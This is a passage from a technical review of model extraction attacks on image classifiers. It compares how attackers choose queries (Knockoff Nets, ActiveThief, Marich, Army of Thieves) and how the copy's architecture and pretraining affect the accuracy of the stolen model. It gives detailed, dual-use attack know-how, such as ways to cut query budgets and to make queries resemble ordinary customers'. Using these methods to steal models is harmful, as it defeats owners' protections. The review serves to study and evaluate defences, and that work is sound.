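| OpenImages | 73.6% → 74.2% | 65.6% → 70.1% | 69.9% → 70.2% | 47.0% → 47.7% |

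On the three tasks other than retina scans, choosing queries adaptively rather than at random raises the copy's accuracy by 6 to 8 points with the combined pool, which contains the victims' own training images. The copy of the bird classifier reached the same accuracy with 10,000 adaptive queries as with 60,000 random ones. For an attacker with only unrelated photographs, from ILSVRC or OpenImages, the gains on these tasks are 0.3 to 4.5 points, averaging about 2.

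The large gains with the combined pool came mostly from finding the victims' training images. Orekondy and colleagues tracked which images the strategy chose for the bird victim. During the first 2,000 steps, or about 8,000 pictures, it drew images that overlapped with the victim's roughly 6,000 training images. After using those up, it moved on to related pictures from other collections, such as photographs of ostriches and jaguars. A random draw would have included very few of the training images.

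The strategy also worked with a much smaller combined pool. With a tenth of the images, the Caltech256 copy lost at most 3 points. Removing categories did more damage when the attacker used only the certainty reward, but adding the diversity and loss rewards restored much of the performance.

With ILSVRC, the adaptive copy of the retina classifier was 3.1 points worse than the random one, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the strategy's gains as consistent across victims. They say the adaptive copy did poorly because the victim was confident on every image, so the reward could not separate useful categories from useless ones. That explanation is incomplete, because they also print an ImageNet photograph for which the victim gave three grades nearly equal probabilities (0.30, 0.29 and 0.28). With 1,000 test scans, part of the drop could also be chance.

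The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive strategy, which uses category labels that random choice doesn't need. Orekondy and colleagues also reported results for the set of rewards that had worked best for each kind of pool, which was certainty alone for the combined pool and all three rewards for the others. A real attacker would have to guess which set to use. Without the tree, the strategy needed twice as many queries to bring the bird copy to 50% accuracy, because it had to try 2,129 separate categories.

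### How ActiveThief chooses individual pictures

Pal and colleagues let the partly trained copy pick individual pictures. Their method, which they published at the AAAI conference in 2020 under the name ActiveThief, needs no category labels and works with hard labels. It runs in rounds:

1. Draw a random starting set from the pool.
2. Send these pictures to the victim and record its answers.
3. Train a copy on all the answers collected so far.
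4. Run the copy on every picture that remains in the pool. This is free, because the attacker owns the copy.
5. Use the copy's outputs to select the next batch, and go back to step 2.

In their experiments, Pal and colleagues reserved 20% of the query budget for random pictures for checking the copy during training, used 10% for the starting set and divided the rest equally over ten rounds. A budget of 20,000 queries was therefore split into 4,000 checking pictures, 2,000 starting pictures and ten batches of 1,400. The attacker restarted the copy from the same random weights in every round, so had to train it more than ten times.

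They compared random choice with four ways of selecting a batch of k pictures. In the formulas, ỹ_n is the copy's vector of probabilities for picture x_n.

Uncertainty sampling takes the k pictures with the highest entropy:

H_n = − Σ_j ỹ_{n,j} ln ỹ_{n,j}

The classifier's output for the fox picture had an entropy of 0.746. The maximum for three classes is 1.099, which occurs when the output is split evenly between them, so uncertainty sampling would choose a picture with an even split first.

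K-center selection looks for pictures whose answers differ from those of the pictures already sent. It repeatedly picks

x* = argmax_n min_m ‖ỹ_n − ỹ_m‖²

where m runs over the pictures sent or picked so far. For each candidate, the attacker finds the nearest of these pictures and then takes the candidate for which this nearest distance is largest. Suppose the attacker has sent one picture with the vector (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another with (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The fox has a squared distance of only 0.08 from the first, but a van with (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) is 1.205 away from both. The attacker picks the van and counts it as sent when choosing the next picture.

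The DeepFool-based method takes pictures close to a border between the copy's classes. DeepFool is an existing technique for making adversarial examples. For a classifier with two classes and a score f(x) that changes sign at the border, it shifts the picture by

δ = − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and repeats this until the predicted class changes. If the border is straight, a single step reaches it. A picture with a score of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2 is then 0.3 away from the border. Applied to the copy, with more than two classes, this yields an altered picture x̂_n for each picture in the pool, and the attacker takes the k pictures with the smallest

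d_n = ‖x_n − x̂_n‖²

None of the altered pictures goes to the victim, so the search costs computing time but no queries.

K-center can pick pictures that are varied but uninformative, while the DeepFool-based method can pick many near-duplicates near the same part of a border. The combined method tries to avoid both problems by taking the ρ pictures with the smallest d_n and then using K-center to choose k of them. Pal and colleagues set ρ equal to the total budget. With a budget of 20,000 and a pool of about 100,000, K-center therefore chose each batch of 1,400 from the 20,000 pictures nearest a border.

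### ActiveThief against random choice

Pal and colleagues ran 20 experiments on images, one for each combination of four victim models and five query budgets from 10,000 to 30,000. The combined method gave the highest agreement in 13, K-center in 5 and the DeepFool-based method in 2. The table shows the agreement for random choice and then for the combined method.

| Victim | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Entire pool |
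|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% → 95.4% | 95.9% → 97.7% | 97.4% → 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4% → 73.5% | 69.3% → 83.2% | 71.6% → 83.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% → 61.5% | 71.4% → 73.5% | 76.8% → 78.4% | 81.6% |
| GTSRB | 67.7% → 70.8% | 79.5% → 84.3% | 83.8% → 86.7% | 91.4% |

At 30,000 queries, the combined method beat random choice by 11.8 points on Fashion-MNIST but by only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. For traffic signs, 20,000 selected pictures did slightly better than 30,000 random ones, so the attacker needed a third fewer queries. The reduction was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where 20,000 selected pictures did worse than 25,000 random ones.

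The Fashion-MNIST victim is unusual. Random choice made no progress between 25,000 and 30,000 queries, although querying the entire pool added more than 12 points. The selected pictures achieved nearly all of that gain with 30% of the pool. They evidently included something that random draws had too little of, perhaps pictures the victim assigned to rare classes, but the agreement scores don't show what.

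The number of wins makes the ranking look more certain than it is. More queries should not make a copy worse, yet the combined method's agreement on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.2% at 20,000 queries to 80.8% at 25,000. Differences of 2 points can therefore arise by chance, and several of the wins were by less than 1 point. But if all five methods were equally good, random choice should have come first in about 4 of the 20 experiments, and it never did. Selecting queries carefully probably helps, but the evidence that one selection method is better than another is weaker.

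Using smaller batches sometimes helped further. When Pal and colleagues split 10,000 queries into 20 rounds instead of ten, the best agreement on Fashion-MNIST rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB it rose by less than 0.1 points, despite about twice as many rounds of training.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

Uncertainty sampling is one of the most common active learning methods, but it did comparatively badly in both papers. Pal and colleagues found that it did worse than random choice in 6 of their 20 experiments and was never the best method. Orekondy and colleagues tried rewarding uncertainty instead of certainty on the combined pool, and this did worse than their other rewards.

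They argue that the pictures the classifier was uncertain about were irrelevant. In ordinary active learning, a picture that a classifier can't clearly label as a dog or a wolf is probably a hard case, and its correct label will sharpen the border between the two classes. When the pool contains everything from sofas to volcanoes, a bird classifier can also be uncertain because the picture shows no bird, and the attacker then pays for a label on an irrelevant picture.

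Entropy makes this worse, because it measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. Suppose the copy gives one picture 0.50 dog, 0.49 cat and 0.01 truck, and another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first is almost on the border between dogs and cats, but its entropy is 0.74, against 0.95 for the second, so uncertainty sampling chooses the second. Ranking pictures by the gap between the two largest probabilities would reverse the order, since the gaps are 0.01 and 0.40. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) tested both scores in attacks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the gap gave higher accuracy with fewer queries.

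The 1,400 pictures with the highest entropy may also be redundant. If the copy is uncertain about them all for the same reason, the victim's answers to most of them add little. K-center is designed to avoid this. In the early rounds, the copy has also been trained on so few answers that its uncertainty is weak evidence about the victim.

The certainty reward and the DeepFool-based method can both help because they concern different networks. The certainty reward favours pictures that the victim classifies confidently, a sign that they are relevant to the task. The DeepFool-based method picks pictures near the copy's decision border, which suggests the attacker still has something to learn from them. In Knockoff Nets, the best rewards for unrelated photographs combined the two ideas by scoring pictures highly when the victim was confident and the copy disagreed with it.

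### Marich and the effect of the copy's starting point

Later attacks tried to get more from fewer queries. *Marich*, by Karmakar and Basu (2023), uses only hard labels and selects each batch in three stages:

1. Take the B pictures for which the copy's prediction has the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, compute how the entropy would change with small changes to the pixels, which is the gradient ∇_x H. Group the gradients into as many clusters as the victim has classes, and keep the γ_1 B pictures nearest the cluster centres.
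3. Among the pictures already sent, find those where the copy and the victim disagree most. From the pictures left after stage 2, send the γ_1 γ_2 B that most resemble them.

The researchers set γ_1 and γ_2 to 0.8, so a batch of 750 shrinks to 600 and then to 480. They put the fastest stage first. In a test, selecting 100 of 4,500 pictures took 1.8 seconds by entropy, 10.6 seconds by gradients and 41.6 seconds by disagreement.

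They derived the method from the goal of matching the victim's whole distribution of answers. They showed that an attacker can pursue this goal by making

− (average loss between victim and copy) + (entropy of the copy's predictions)

as large as possible over both the copy's weights and the choice of queries. Taken literally, this favours queries on which the copy already agrees with the victim, whereas stage 3 looks for the opposite. The case for Marich therefore rests mainly on its test results.

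The table compares the accuracy of copies made from queries chosen at random, by the best of four established selection methods, and by Marich. The digit classifiers are logistic regressions, and the CIFAR-10 victim is a ResNet.

| Victim and copy | Pool | Queries | Random | Best established method | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, same type of copy | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9% | 52.6% | 74.0% |
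| Digit classifier, same type of copy | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 69.2% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network as copy | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 as copy | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.7% |

The last two rows have the same victim, pool and number of queries. With a small network as the copy, Marich beat random choice by 15.4 points. With a pretrained ResNet-18, the advantage was 1.2 points, less than the spread of 2.0 points between repeated runs with random choice. Replacing the small network with the pretrained one raised the random attack's score by about 30 points, roughly twice the gain from using Marich with the small network. An attacker who can download a pretrained network therefore has little reason to use Marich on this task.

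The choice of settings may also make Marich look better than it would in a real attack. Karmakar and Basu searched for the best batch size and starting set in each experiment, and an attacker would need extra queries to do the same. They left out the full ActiveThief attack, saying that it needs the victim's probabilities, although its main experiments used hard labels. They included K-center and entropy as separate methods, and neither beat random choice in the third row.

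### Five copies instead of one

In *Army of Thieves*, by Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), the attacker trains five copies because a single copy is unreliable. The copies start as pretrained networks with different architectures, and the attacker sends pictures on which they are collectively unsure. One version measures this uncertainty by averaging the five probability vectors and computing the entropy of the average. The other computes the entropy of the networks' votes. If three networks answer "dog", one "cat" and one "truck", the vote shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. It is 0 when all five agree and 1.61 when all five differ.

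The victims were ResNet-34 networks that returned hard labels, and the attacker could send 30,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The attacker started with a random set, then selected 2,700 photographs in each round. The table gives accuracies for single copies, which have the victim's architecture, and for groups of five, which answer by majority vote.

| Copy and selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
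|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The victim itself) | 92.2% | 61.4% | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| One network, random | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| One network, entropy | 74.2% | 40.6% | 54.1% | 29.4% |
| One network, K-center | 74.2% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Five networks, averaged entropy | 81.9% | 48.6% | 62.8% | 38.8% |
| Five networks, votes | 82.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 33.3% |

Random choice beat entropy on all four tasks and K-center on three, though some of the gaps were tiny. Pal and colleagues had reported better results for these two ActiveThief methods. Pool size may be one reason for the difference. Pal and colleagues took about 2% of their pool in each round at this budget, whereas 2,700 pictures are about 0.2% of ImageNet. The most extreme 0.2% probably contains a larger share of odd pictures that confuse any classifier than the most extreme 2% does. Jindal and colleagues did not test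 ActiveThief's combined method, which had done best in the original experiments.

The five networks did clearly better than a single network trained on randomly chosen pictures, except for the voting version on birds. But this doesn't show that they chose better pictures, since five networks voting together are usually more accurate than one, whatever pictures they trained on. The ResNet-34 in the group, which learned from the selected pictures, can be compared directly with the single ResNet-34 trained on random ones. Its best accuracy was 74.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.8% on CIFAR-100, 59.4% on Caltech256 and 36.3% on birds, which is 1.4 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 0.8, 0.4 and 2.5 points better on the others. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the additional networks. Training the same five on 30,000 random photographs would test this.

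K-center was more useful as an addition to other methods. Adding it to the group of five raised accuracy by about 6.5 points on birds and at least 5 on Caltech256, but made little difference on the two CIFAR tasks. Jindal and colleagues also list results for an earlier attack, Black-Box Dissector, whose copy of the bird classifier improved from 36.3% to 44.4% accuracy with K-center. Variety may matter more when the victim has 200 or more classes, because a batch can easily miss many of them.

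*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) supports this for a different kind of classifier. It copied networks that classify the points of a graph, such as a set of linked records. With few queries, its selected points covered more classes than random ones. The difference disappeared as the number of queries grew, because random selection eventually reached every class too.

### Selection against access to data

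By 2025, choosing queries was common in these attacks. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, lists 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers, 18 of which selected or optimised their queries. Eight used active learning, the most common technique. Others trained a selection policy by reinforcement learning, as in Knockoff Nets, or grouped similar pictures first. Yang and colleagues place MExMI (2022) in the same line of work as Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief. It combines copying with membership inference, which guesses whether a picture was in the victim's training set.

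The gains are also modest in ordinary active learning. Shafran and colleagues note that advanced methods on CIFAR-10 improve on simpler ones by up to 7% with labels for 5% of the dataset, and by up to 5% with labels for 10%. *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that random choice has matched most complex strategies in earlier comparisons. Shafran and colleagues consider the attacker's data more important than the selection method, and they call for more tests at budgets below 5% of the dataset, where good selection should matter most.

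Knockoff Nets supports their ranking of data above selection. For birds, a copy trained on 60,000 adaptively chosen ImageNet photographs was slightly less accurate (69.7%) than one trained on the victim's own training images (70.3%), although there were far fewer of those. But the same experiments show that the two factors depend on each other. When the victim's images were mixed with 2.2 million others, random choice gained almost nothing from them, while adaptive choice gained 6.4 points.

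The small gain with ImageNet also suggests that a shortage of birds was not the main thing holding back the copy trained on randomly chosen photographs. ImageNet has roughly 70,000 photographs of birds, enough to use up the entire budget, and the adaptive strategy did draw mostly on birds and other animals. Yet the copy improved by only 1.7 points. Extra pictures of the wrong species may have added little once the copy had seen a few thousand birds, or the copy may have learned nearly as much from the other photographs.

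Many later studies omit careful query selection. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) tested their defence against Knockoff Nets without adaptive queries, and they describe this form of the attack as state of the art. They also wanted the attacker's queries to look like those of ordinary customers, since owners can sometimes detect carefully crafted or ordered queries. Orekondy and colleagues themselves chose pictures at random when they attacked a commercial service, because their pictures had no useful category labels.

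When an attacker has a pretrained network and tens of thousands of queries, choosing the queries carefully usually adds only a few points, so random choice is a reasonable substitute in tests of a defence. It is a poorer substitute when the attacker has a small network or only one or two thousand queries. On the digit classifier, Marich gained 27 points over random choice with 1,863 queries, so a defence that succeeds against random queries may still fail against such an attacker who chooses them carefully.

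## What the copy's architecture and pretraining contribute

The attacker also has to choose a network to train, usually without knowing the victim's architecture, and may pick one that is too small, too large or from a different family. Whether the copy starts from random or pretrained weights usually matters more than its architecture. Pretraining also makes it harder to judge how well copying with unrelated photographs works, because it may account for part of the copy's accuracy.

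### Guessing the victim's architecture

Orekondy and colleagues tried seven architectures for copying two victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16. The architectures ranged from AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, to ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, which have more than a hundred layers each. AlexNet made the worst copies, and the most complex networks made the best. Copying also worked across families, with a ResNet-34 copying the VGG-16 about as well as a VGG-16 copied the ResNet-34. An attacker who can't identify the victim's architecture can therefore pick a large modern one.

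All these copies started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison reflects pretraining as well as size. The newer designs classify ImageNet much better than AlexNet, so they start the attack with better features, even though AlexNet has about twice as many weights as DenseNet-161.

When Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial face-analysis service, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-101 did about equally well, and they concluded that the smaller network was enough for this task. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, suggest instead that large copies did better in the main experiments because their pretraining provided more information about the features the victim had started with, an advantage that disappears if the service started from something else. Neither group tested its explanation.

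Pal and colleagues compared architectures without pretraining. They built small, medium and large networks with two, three and four blocks of layers, and used each size both as victim and as copy. The attacker received hard labels. The medium-sized pairs have the same scores as in the full-pool experiment, so the attacker apparently sent all 100,000 ImageNet photographs in the pool. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement for a small, a medium and a large copy.

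| Victim's size | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98.7 / 98.2 / 97.6 | 87.2 / 80.2 / 75.3 | 78.3 / 76.8 / 74.5 | 95.0 / 92.3 / 86.9 |
| Medium | 97.2 / 98.8 / 98.1 | 81.5 / 84.2 / 79.9 | 80.7 / 81.6 / 81.8 | 90.1 / 91.4 / 91.3 |
| Large | 96.8 / 98.1 / 98.4 | 79.8 / 73.4 / 84.0 | 74.3 / 79.2 / 78.8 | 81.0 / 86.5 / 84.7 |

The copy that was the same size as the victim did best in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and was within 2 points of the best in the other three. Guessing the victim's size wrong could produce a much worse copy. Against the small Fashion-MNIST victim, the large copy scored 12 points lower than the small one.

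Pal and colleagues think a copy that is too small can't represent the victim's answers, while one that is too large overfits, learning quirks of the query photographs that don't carry over to the task. This is plausible for most of the table, but it doesn't explain the results for the large Fashion-MNIST victim, where the medium copy did worse than both the small and the large one. Some of these differences must be chance. Zhang and colleagues found that very long training, which normally causes overfitting, kept improving their copies. They used soft labels, which give a large network more to learn from each picture than hard labels do.

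A similar comparison on Fashion-MNIST used three networks of about 100,000, 400,000 and 4 million weights, none of them pretrained, and only random noise as queries. The paper concludes that neither a larger copy nor one that matches the victim is reliably best. Its figures support the conclusion about size but not the one about matching, because the matching copy was the most accurate against each of the three victims. In the clearest case, it reached 62.6%, while the other copies reached 25.1% or less.

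These findings are compatible with those of Orekondy and colleagues. A large network that starts from random weights has to learn all its features from the victim's outputs, and 100,000 hard labels may be too few for that. A large pretrained network already has useful features and mainly has to adapt them, so its size is less of a disadvantage.

Oliynyk and colleagues found that pretraining the copy can matter more than matching the victim's architecture. One of their CIFAR-10 victims was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights and no pretraining. To copy it, they trained another SimpleNet from random weights and two pretrained ResNets, using CIFAR-10 images and the victim's hard labels.

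| Copy of the SimpleNet victim | Agreement after 1,000 queries | After 10,000 | After 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from random weights | 50.4% | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 81.3% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 80.0% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

With 1,000 queries, the copy with the right architecture agreed with the victim on the test images 30 percentage points less often than the pretrained copies did. By 45,000 queries, the gap had almost closed. The ResNet-34 overtook the ResNet-18 only with 20,000 queries or more, which supports Oliynyk and colleagues' advice to match the copy's size to the attacker's data rather than to the victim. They note that most earlier studies recommended a copy at least as complex as the victim, while a few found that more complex copies did worse.

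### Victims trained from scratch

The attacker can pretrain the copy but cannot control whether the owner pretrained the victim. Atli and colleagues tested whether the Knockoff Nets attack still works when the victim is not pretrained. They trained two victims from random weights, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, then attacked them with the same pretrained copies and ImageNet photographs as before. The table gives accuracies, with relative accuracy in brackets.

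| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97) | 90.1% (0.92) |
| Traffic signs, five layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59) | 56.2% (0.61) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93) | 82.9% (0.87) |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73) | 64.7% (0.76) |

Replacing the ResNet-34 copy with a VGG-16 lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the pretrained victims and raised it slightly for the others. Replacing the victim lowered relative accuracy by 0.38 on traffic signs and 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

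The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, because 0.73 is only slightly below the 0.75 that Atli and colleagues got against the pretrained victim in their later experiment. For traffic signs, they got 0.94 in that later experiment, so the drop there looks real.

The cause is harder to identify because pretraining was not the only thing that changed. The new victims also had far fewer layers, a different training algorithm and lower accuracy. Their input images were probably smaller too, since Atli and colleagues list both 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels for these datasets and enlarged the images for the pretrained networks. A victim that shrinks an ImageNet photograph to 32 × 32 pixels may respond to little more than its colours and rough shapes. A copy that receives the full photograph then has to learn to ignore most of the detail.

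Oliynyk and colleagues trained two ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, one from scratch and one from ImageNet weights, and copied each with a pretrained model of the same architecture, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The copies reached 96.7% and 96.5% accuracy, so training from scratch did not protect the model from theft. With images of the same ten classes from another collection, CINIC-10, pretrained ResNet-18 copies reached 89.4% for the victim trained from scratch and 91.4% for the pretrained one, which is 0.96 and 0.94 of the victims' own accuracy.

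The query images may explain why this result differs so much from the one on traffic signs. Two accurate classifiers mostly give the same answers on pictures of the task, however they learned their features. An unrelated photograph, such as one of a sofa, has no right answer, and the victim's output depends on which features it uses. A pretrained copy can reproduce that output easily if the victim's features resemble its own, but has to learn unfamiliar features if they don't. If this explanation is right, training the victim from scratch protects its owner mainly against attackers who lack relevant pictures. Testing it would require sending unrelated photographs to the two ResNet-34 victims.

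Oliynyk and colleagues also trained copies on 45,000 pictures of the ten classes made with an image generator. SimpleNet copies, which had no pretraining, agreed with the two victims trained from scratch on 68% of test images and with the pretrained victim on only 51%. Pretrained ResNet-18 copies, given the same kind of pictures, agreed with the victims trained from scratch on 79% and 77% of test images, and with the pretrained one on 74%. The pretrained copies matched all three victims better, though their architecture was also different. This suggests starting from a pretrained model however the victim was trained, whereas Oliynyk and colleagues, based on the SimpleNet results and similar ones, advise attackers to start the copy the way the owner started the victim.

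### Separating pretraining from copying

In the main experiments of Orekondy and colleagues, both the victim and the copy are ResNet-34s that start from ImageNet weights, and in many of the attacks the queries are ImageNet photographs too. The copy therefore has three possible advantages that have nothing to do with the victim's answers:

- It can already recognize edges, textures and parts of objects.
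- Its features resemble the ones the victim started with.
- It has already learned from the photographs that the attacker sends.

The last of these can't be essential, because OpenImages photographs worked almost as well as ImageNet ones. The other two could still be essential, and they also affect the comparison of class overlap with the quality of the copy, because a task that overlaps with ImageNet overlaps with the pretraining data as well as the query pool. The Caltech256 copy may have done best because its starting weights were trained on labelled pictures of many of the same objects.

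Pretraining alone would not give the attacker a working copy. The new final layer starts from random weights, so before the first query the copy's predictions are no better than chance. Everything the copy learns about the victim's classes comes from the victim's answers, and pretraining determines how much it can learn from each one. Because the two work together, it makes little sense to attribute a certain percentage of the copy's accuracy to pretraining, but researchers can measure how much worse the copy gets without it.

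Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialized copies of a Caltech256 classifier. They used the random version of Knockoff Nets with soft labels and 10,000 images from the victim's own training collection. A pretrained ResNet-34 reached 78.1% accuracy, almost the same as the victim's 78.4%. Starting from random weights, a ResNet-34 reached 20.1%, a ResNet-18 reached 21.8%, and a ResNet-50 reached 21.1%.

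The drop of 58 points is partly due to the small transfer set. Ten thousand images are about 39 per class, which is very few for training a deep network from scratch, regardless of who supplies the labels. More queries can make up for missing pretraining. When the victim was an ImageNet classifier and the attacker sent ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 18.1% with 100,000 queries and 77.8% with a million. Oliynyk and colleagues add that the pretraining data overlapped with the victim's training data, which would make the pretrained copy look better than it should.

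Results with unrelated photographs are similar. Zhang and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a Caltech256 victim with 85.2% accuracy, and their copy, a ResNet-18 without pretraining, reached 29.7%. Atli and colleagues used the same number of ImageNet photographs against a less accurate victim, and their copy, a pretrained ResNet-34, reached 72.2%. The claim that any large, varied set of photographs is enough therefore holds only if the attacker also has a pretrained network, at least for full-sized photographs and around 100,000 queries.

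An attacker with 10,000 in-distribution images but no pretraining did far worse than attackers with ImageNet photographs and a pretrained network. This comparison also qualifies Shafran and colleagues' view that access to in-distribution data matters more than other factors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shared pretraining gives the attacker prior knowledge specific to the victim. Their experiment can't establish this, because it included no copy pretrained in a different way from the victim. An experiment in the supplement to Knockoff Nets comes closer. Orekondy and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from random weights. They started the copies either from random weights or from weights trained on the query pool's labels, which an attacker with a labelled pool could do. After 50,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 78.9% accuracy with pretraining and 46.5%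 without it. Orekondy and colleagues write that these queries came from the victim's distribution, but the query pools were CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so this is probably a misprint.

The victim was not pretrained, so the 32-point gain must come from the general visual skill the copy learned in pretraining. This is evidence that pretraining helps even when the two networks start with nothing in common. The copy without pretraining still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it learned a good deal from the victim's answers alone.

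Other experiments give stronger evidence that copying works without pretraining, at least for small pictures. Pal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 copy from random weights on ImageNet photographs, and it agreed with its victim on 81.6% of test images even though the victim returned only hard labels. On handwritten digits, Orekondy and colleagues recovered 98% of the victim's accuracy with every query pool they tried, including pictures of clothes and Japanese characters. Zhang and colleagues sent handwritten digits to a clothing classifier and got a copy with 66.7% accuracy. The gap between 46.5% and 81.6% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the lower figure reflects the networks or the training method more than a limit on what a copy can learn from unrelated pictures.

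A controlled test of pretraining's effect would keep the task, architecture, set of unrelated photographs and query budget fixed, and cover all four combinations of victim and copy, each with or without pretraining. It should also include a copy pretrained on different images from the victim's, to show whether sharing the victim's starting weights helps more than pretraining in general. The query photographs should come from outside both pretraining datasets.

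Researchers have run parts of this test. Zhang and colleagues removed the copy's pretraining, Oliynyk and colleagues removed the victim's, and Orekondy and colleagues varied the copy's pretraining when the victim had none. But these experiments used different tasks, networks and query images, and nobody seems to have run the full test on one task with unrelated photographs.

### Classifiers built on foundation models

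Jagielski and colleagues point out that many image classifiers start from public pretrained networks, which an attacker can also download. Owners increasingly use foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) studied whether building a classifier on a foundation model makes it easier to copy.

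Most of Raj and Varma's foundation models are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. Three of these, with 22, 86 and 303 million weights, had been pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures in about 22,000 categories. They also tested CLIP, a transformer pretrained to match about two billion pictures with their captions. For comparison, they used ResNets pretrained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

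In the main experiments, the owner used linear probing, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a new final layer. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received hard labels. The table shows agreement for copies built on the largest transformer, ViT-L, and for copies built on the same pretrained network as the victim.

| Victim's pretrained network | CIFAR-10: ViT-L copy, same network | Indoor67: ViT-L copy, same network | Caltech256: ViT-L copy, same network |
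|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2%, 69.4% | 40.2%, 41.9% | 46.2%, 25.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.9%, 72.4% | 39.6%, 45.2% | 52.4%, 44.9% |
| ViT-S (22 million weights) | 82.3%, 84.6% | 49.7%, 58.7% | 54.2%, 61.2% |
| ViT-L (303 million weights) | 94.3%, 94.7% | 60.5%, 58.5% | 62.9%, 61.0% |
| CLIP | –, 90.7% | –, 69.7% | –, 71.4% |

The ViT-S row is the best evidence that shared pretraining helps. A copy built on the victim's own small transformer scored 2 to 9 points higher than one built on a transformer with 14 times as many weights. Both transformers had learned from the same pretraining collection, so the advantage seems to come from sharing the victim's features. The ViT-L row gives a rough idea of chance variation, because both columns describe a ViT-L copy of a ViT-L victim, and they differ by up to 2 points.

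If the victim was trained by linear probing, an attacker with the same pretrained network already has the victim's exact features and only needs to recover the final layer. This is the simplified case in which 513 suitable soft labels would be enough for a ResNet-34. Hard labels contain much less information, which is one reason copies trained on 5,000 of them still fell well short of full agreement with the victim on Indoor67 and Caltech256.

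Using the victim's own architecture helped less when the victim was a ResNet. On Caltech256, the ViT-L copy beat the copy with the victim's architecture by 7 to 21 points for all four ResNets that Raj and Varma tested. A strong pretrained network can therefore produce a better copy than the victim's own network if the victim's is weak. When the victim's network was the stronger one, a ResNet copy did poorly: against an Indoor67 victim built on the 86-million-weight transformer, a ResNet-34 copy reached only 25.4% agreement, while a ViT-L copy reached 46.8%.

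Raj and Varma conclude that classifiers built on foundation models are more vulnerable to theft. That is true if vulnerability means how often the copy agrees with its victim, but the victims built on foundation models were also much more accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduce a victim's correct answers far more reliably than its mistakes, so a more accurate victim tends to give higher agreement. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L copy of the ResNet-34 victim was more accurate than the victim itself (88.9% against 82.0%). Much of the disagreement between the two came from pictures that the copy got right and the victim got wrong, which would do little to make the copy less useful to a thief.

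Attackers got a more accurate copy from the more accurate victim, but they did not recover a larger share of its accuracy. On Indoor67, the ViT-L copy reached 59.0% accuracy when the victim was built on ViT-L and 36.9% when it was built on a ResNet-18, but in both cases this was about 0.67 times the victim's accuracy. On Caltech256, the ratio was 0.67 for the ViT-L victim and 0.70 for the ResNet-18 victim.

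The difference between transformer and ResNet victims also shrank when owners trained all the layers, which made the ResNets much more accurate. On Indoor67, the ViT-L copy still agreed more often with the transformers (54% to 56%) than with the ResNets (41% to 49%). But on Caltech256, it agreed with the 86-million-weight transformer on 57.0% of test images and with the ResNet-101 on 61.7%. The transformers were not clearly easier to copy on CIFAR-10 either. Training all the layers also moves the victim's features away from those of the public network, so an attacker who downloads that network no longer has an exact match.

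To exploit a match, the attacker has to know which pretrained network the owner used. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) describes a way to identify it from the pattern of wrong answers on adversarial images, which differs between pretrained networks. An attacker could also train copies from several public networks on one transfer set and keep the copy that best predicts the victim's answers to held-out queries. This takes more computing time but no extra queries, although the copy that predicts best on unrelated photographs may not be the best one for the task.

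## How many queries are needed and how much each answer reveals

An attacker who has downloaded a pretrained network still has to collect the target classifier's answers to train it on. Published attacks use from a few thousand to tens of millions of queries, partly because some answers contain more information than others. An attacker who gets only hard labels (the predicted class, without probabilities) usually has to send more pictures to make an equally good copy than one who also gets the probabilities.

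### Budgets from 5,000 to 20 million queries

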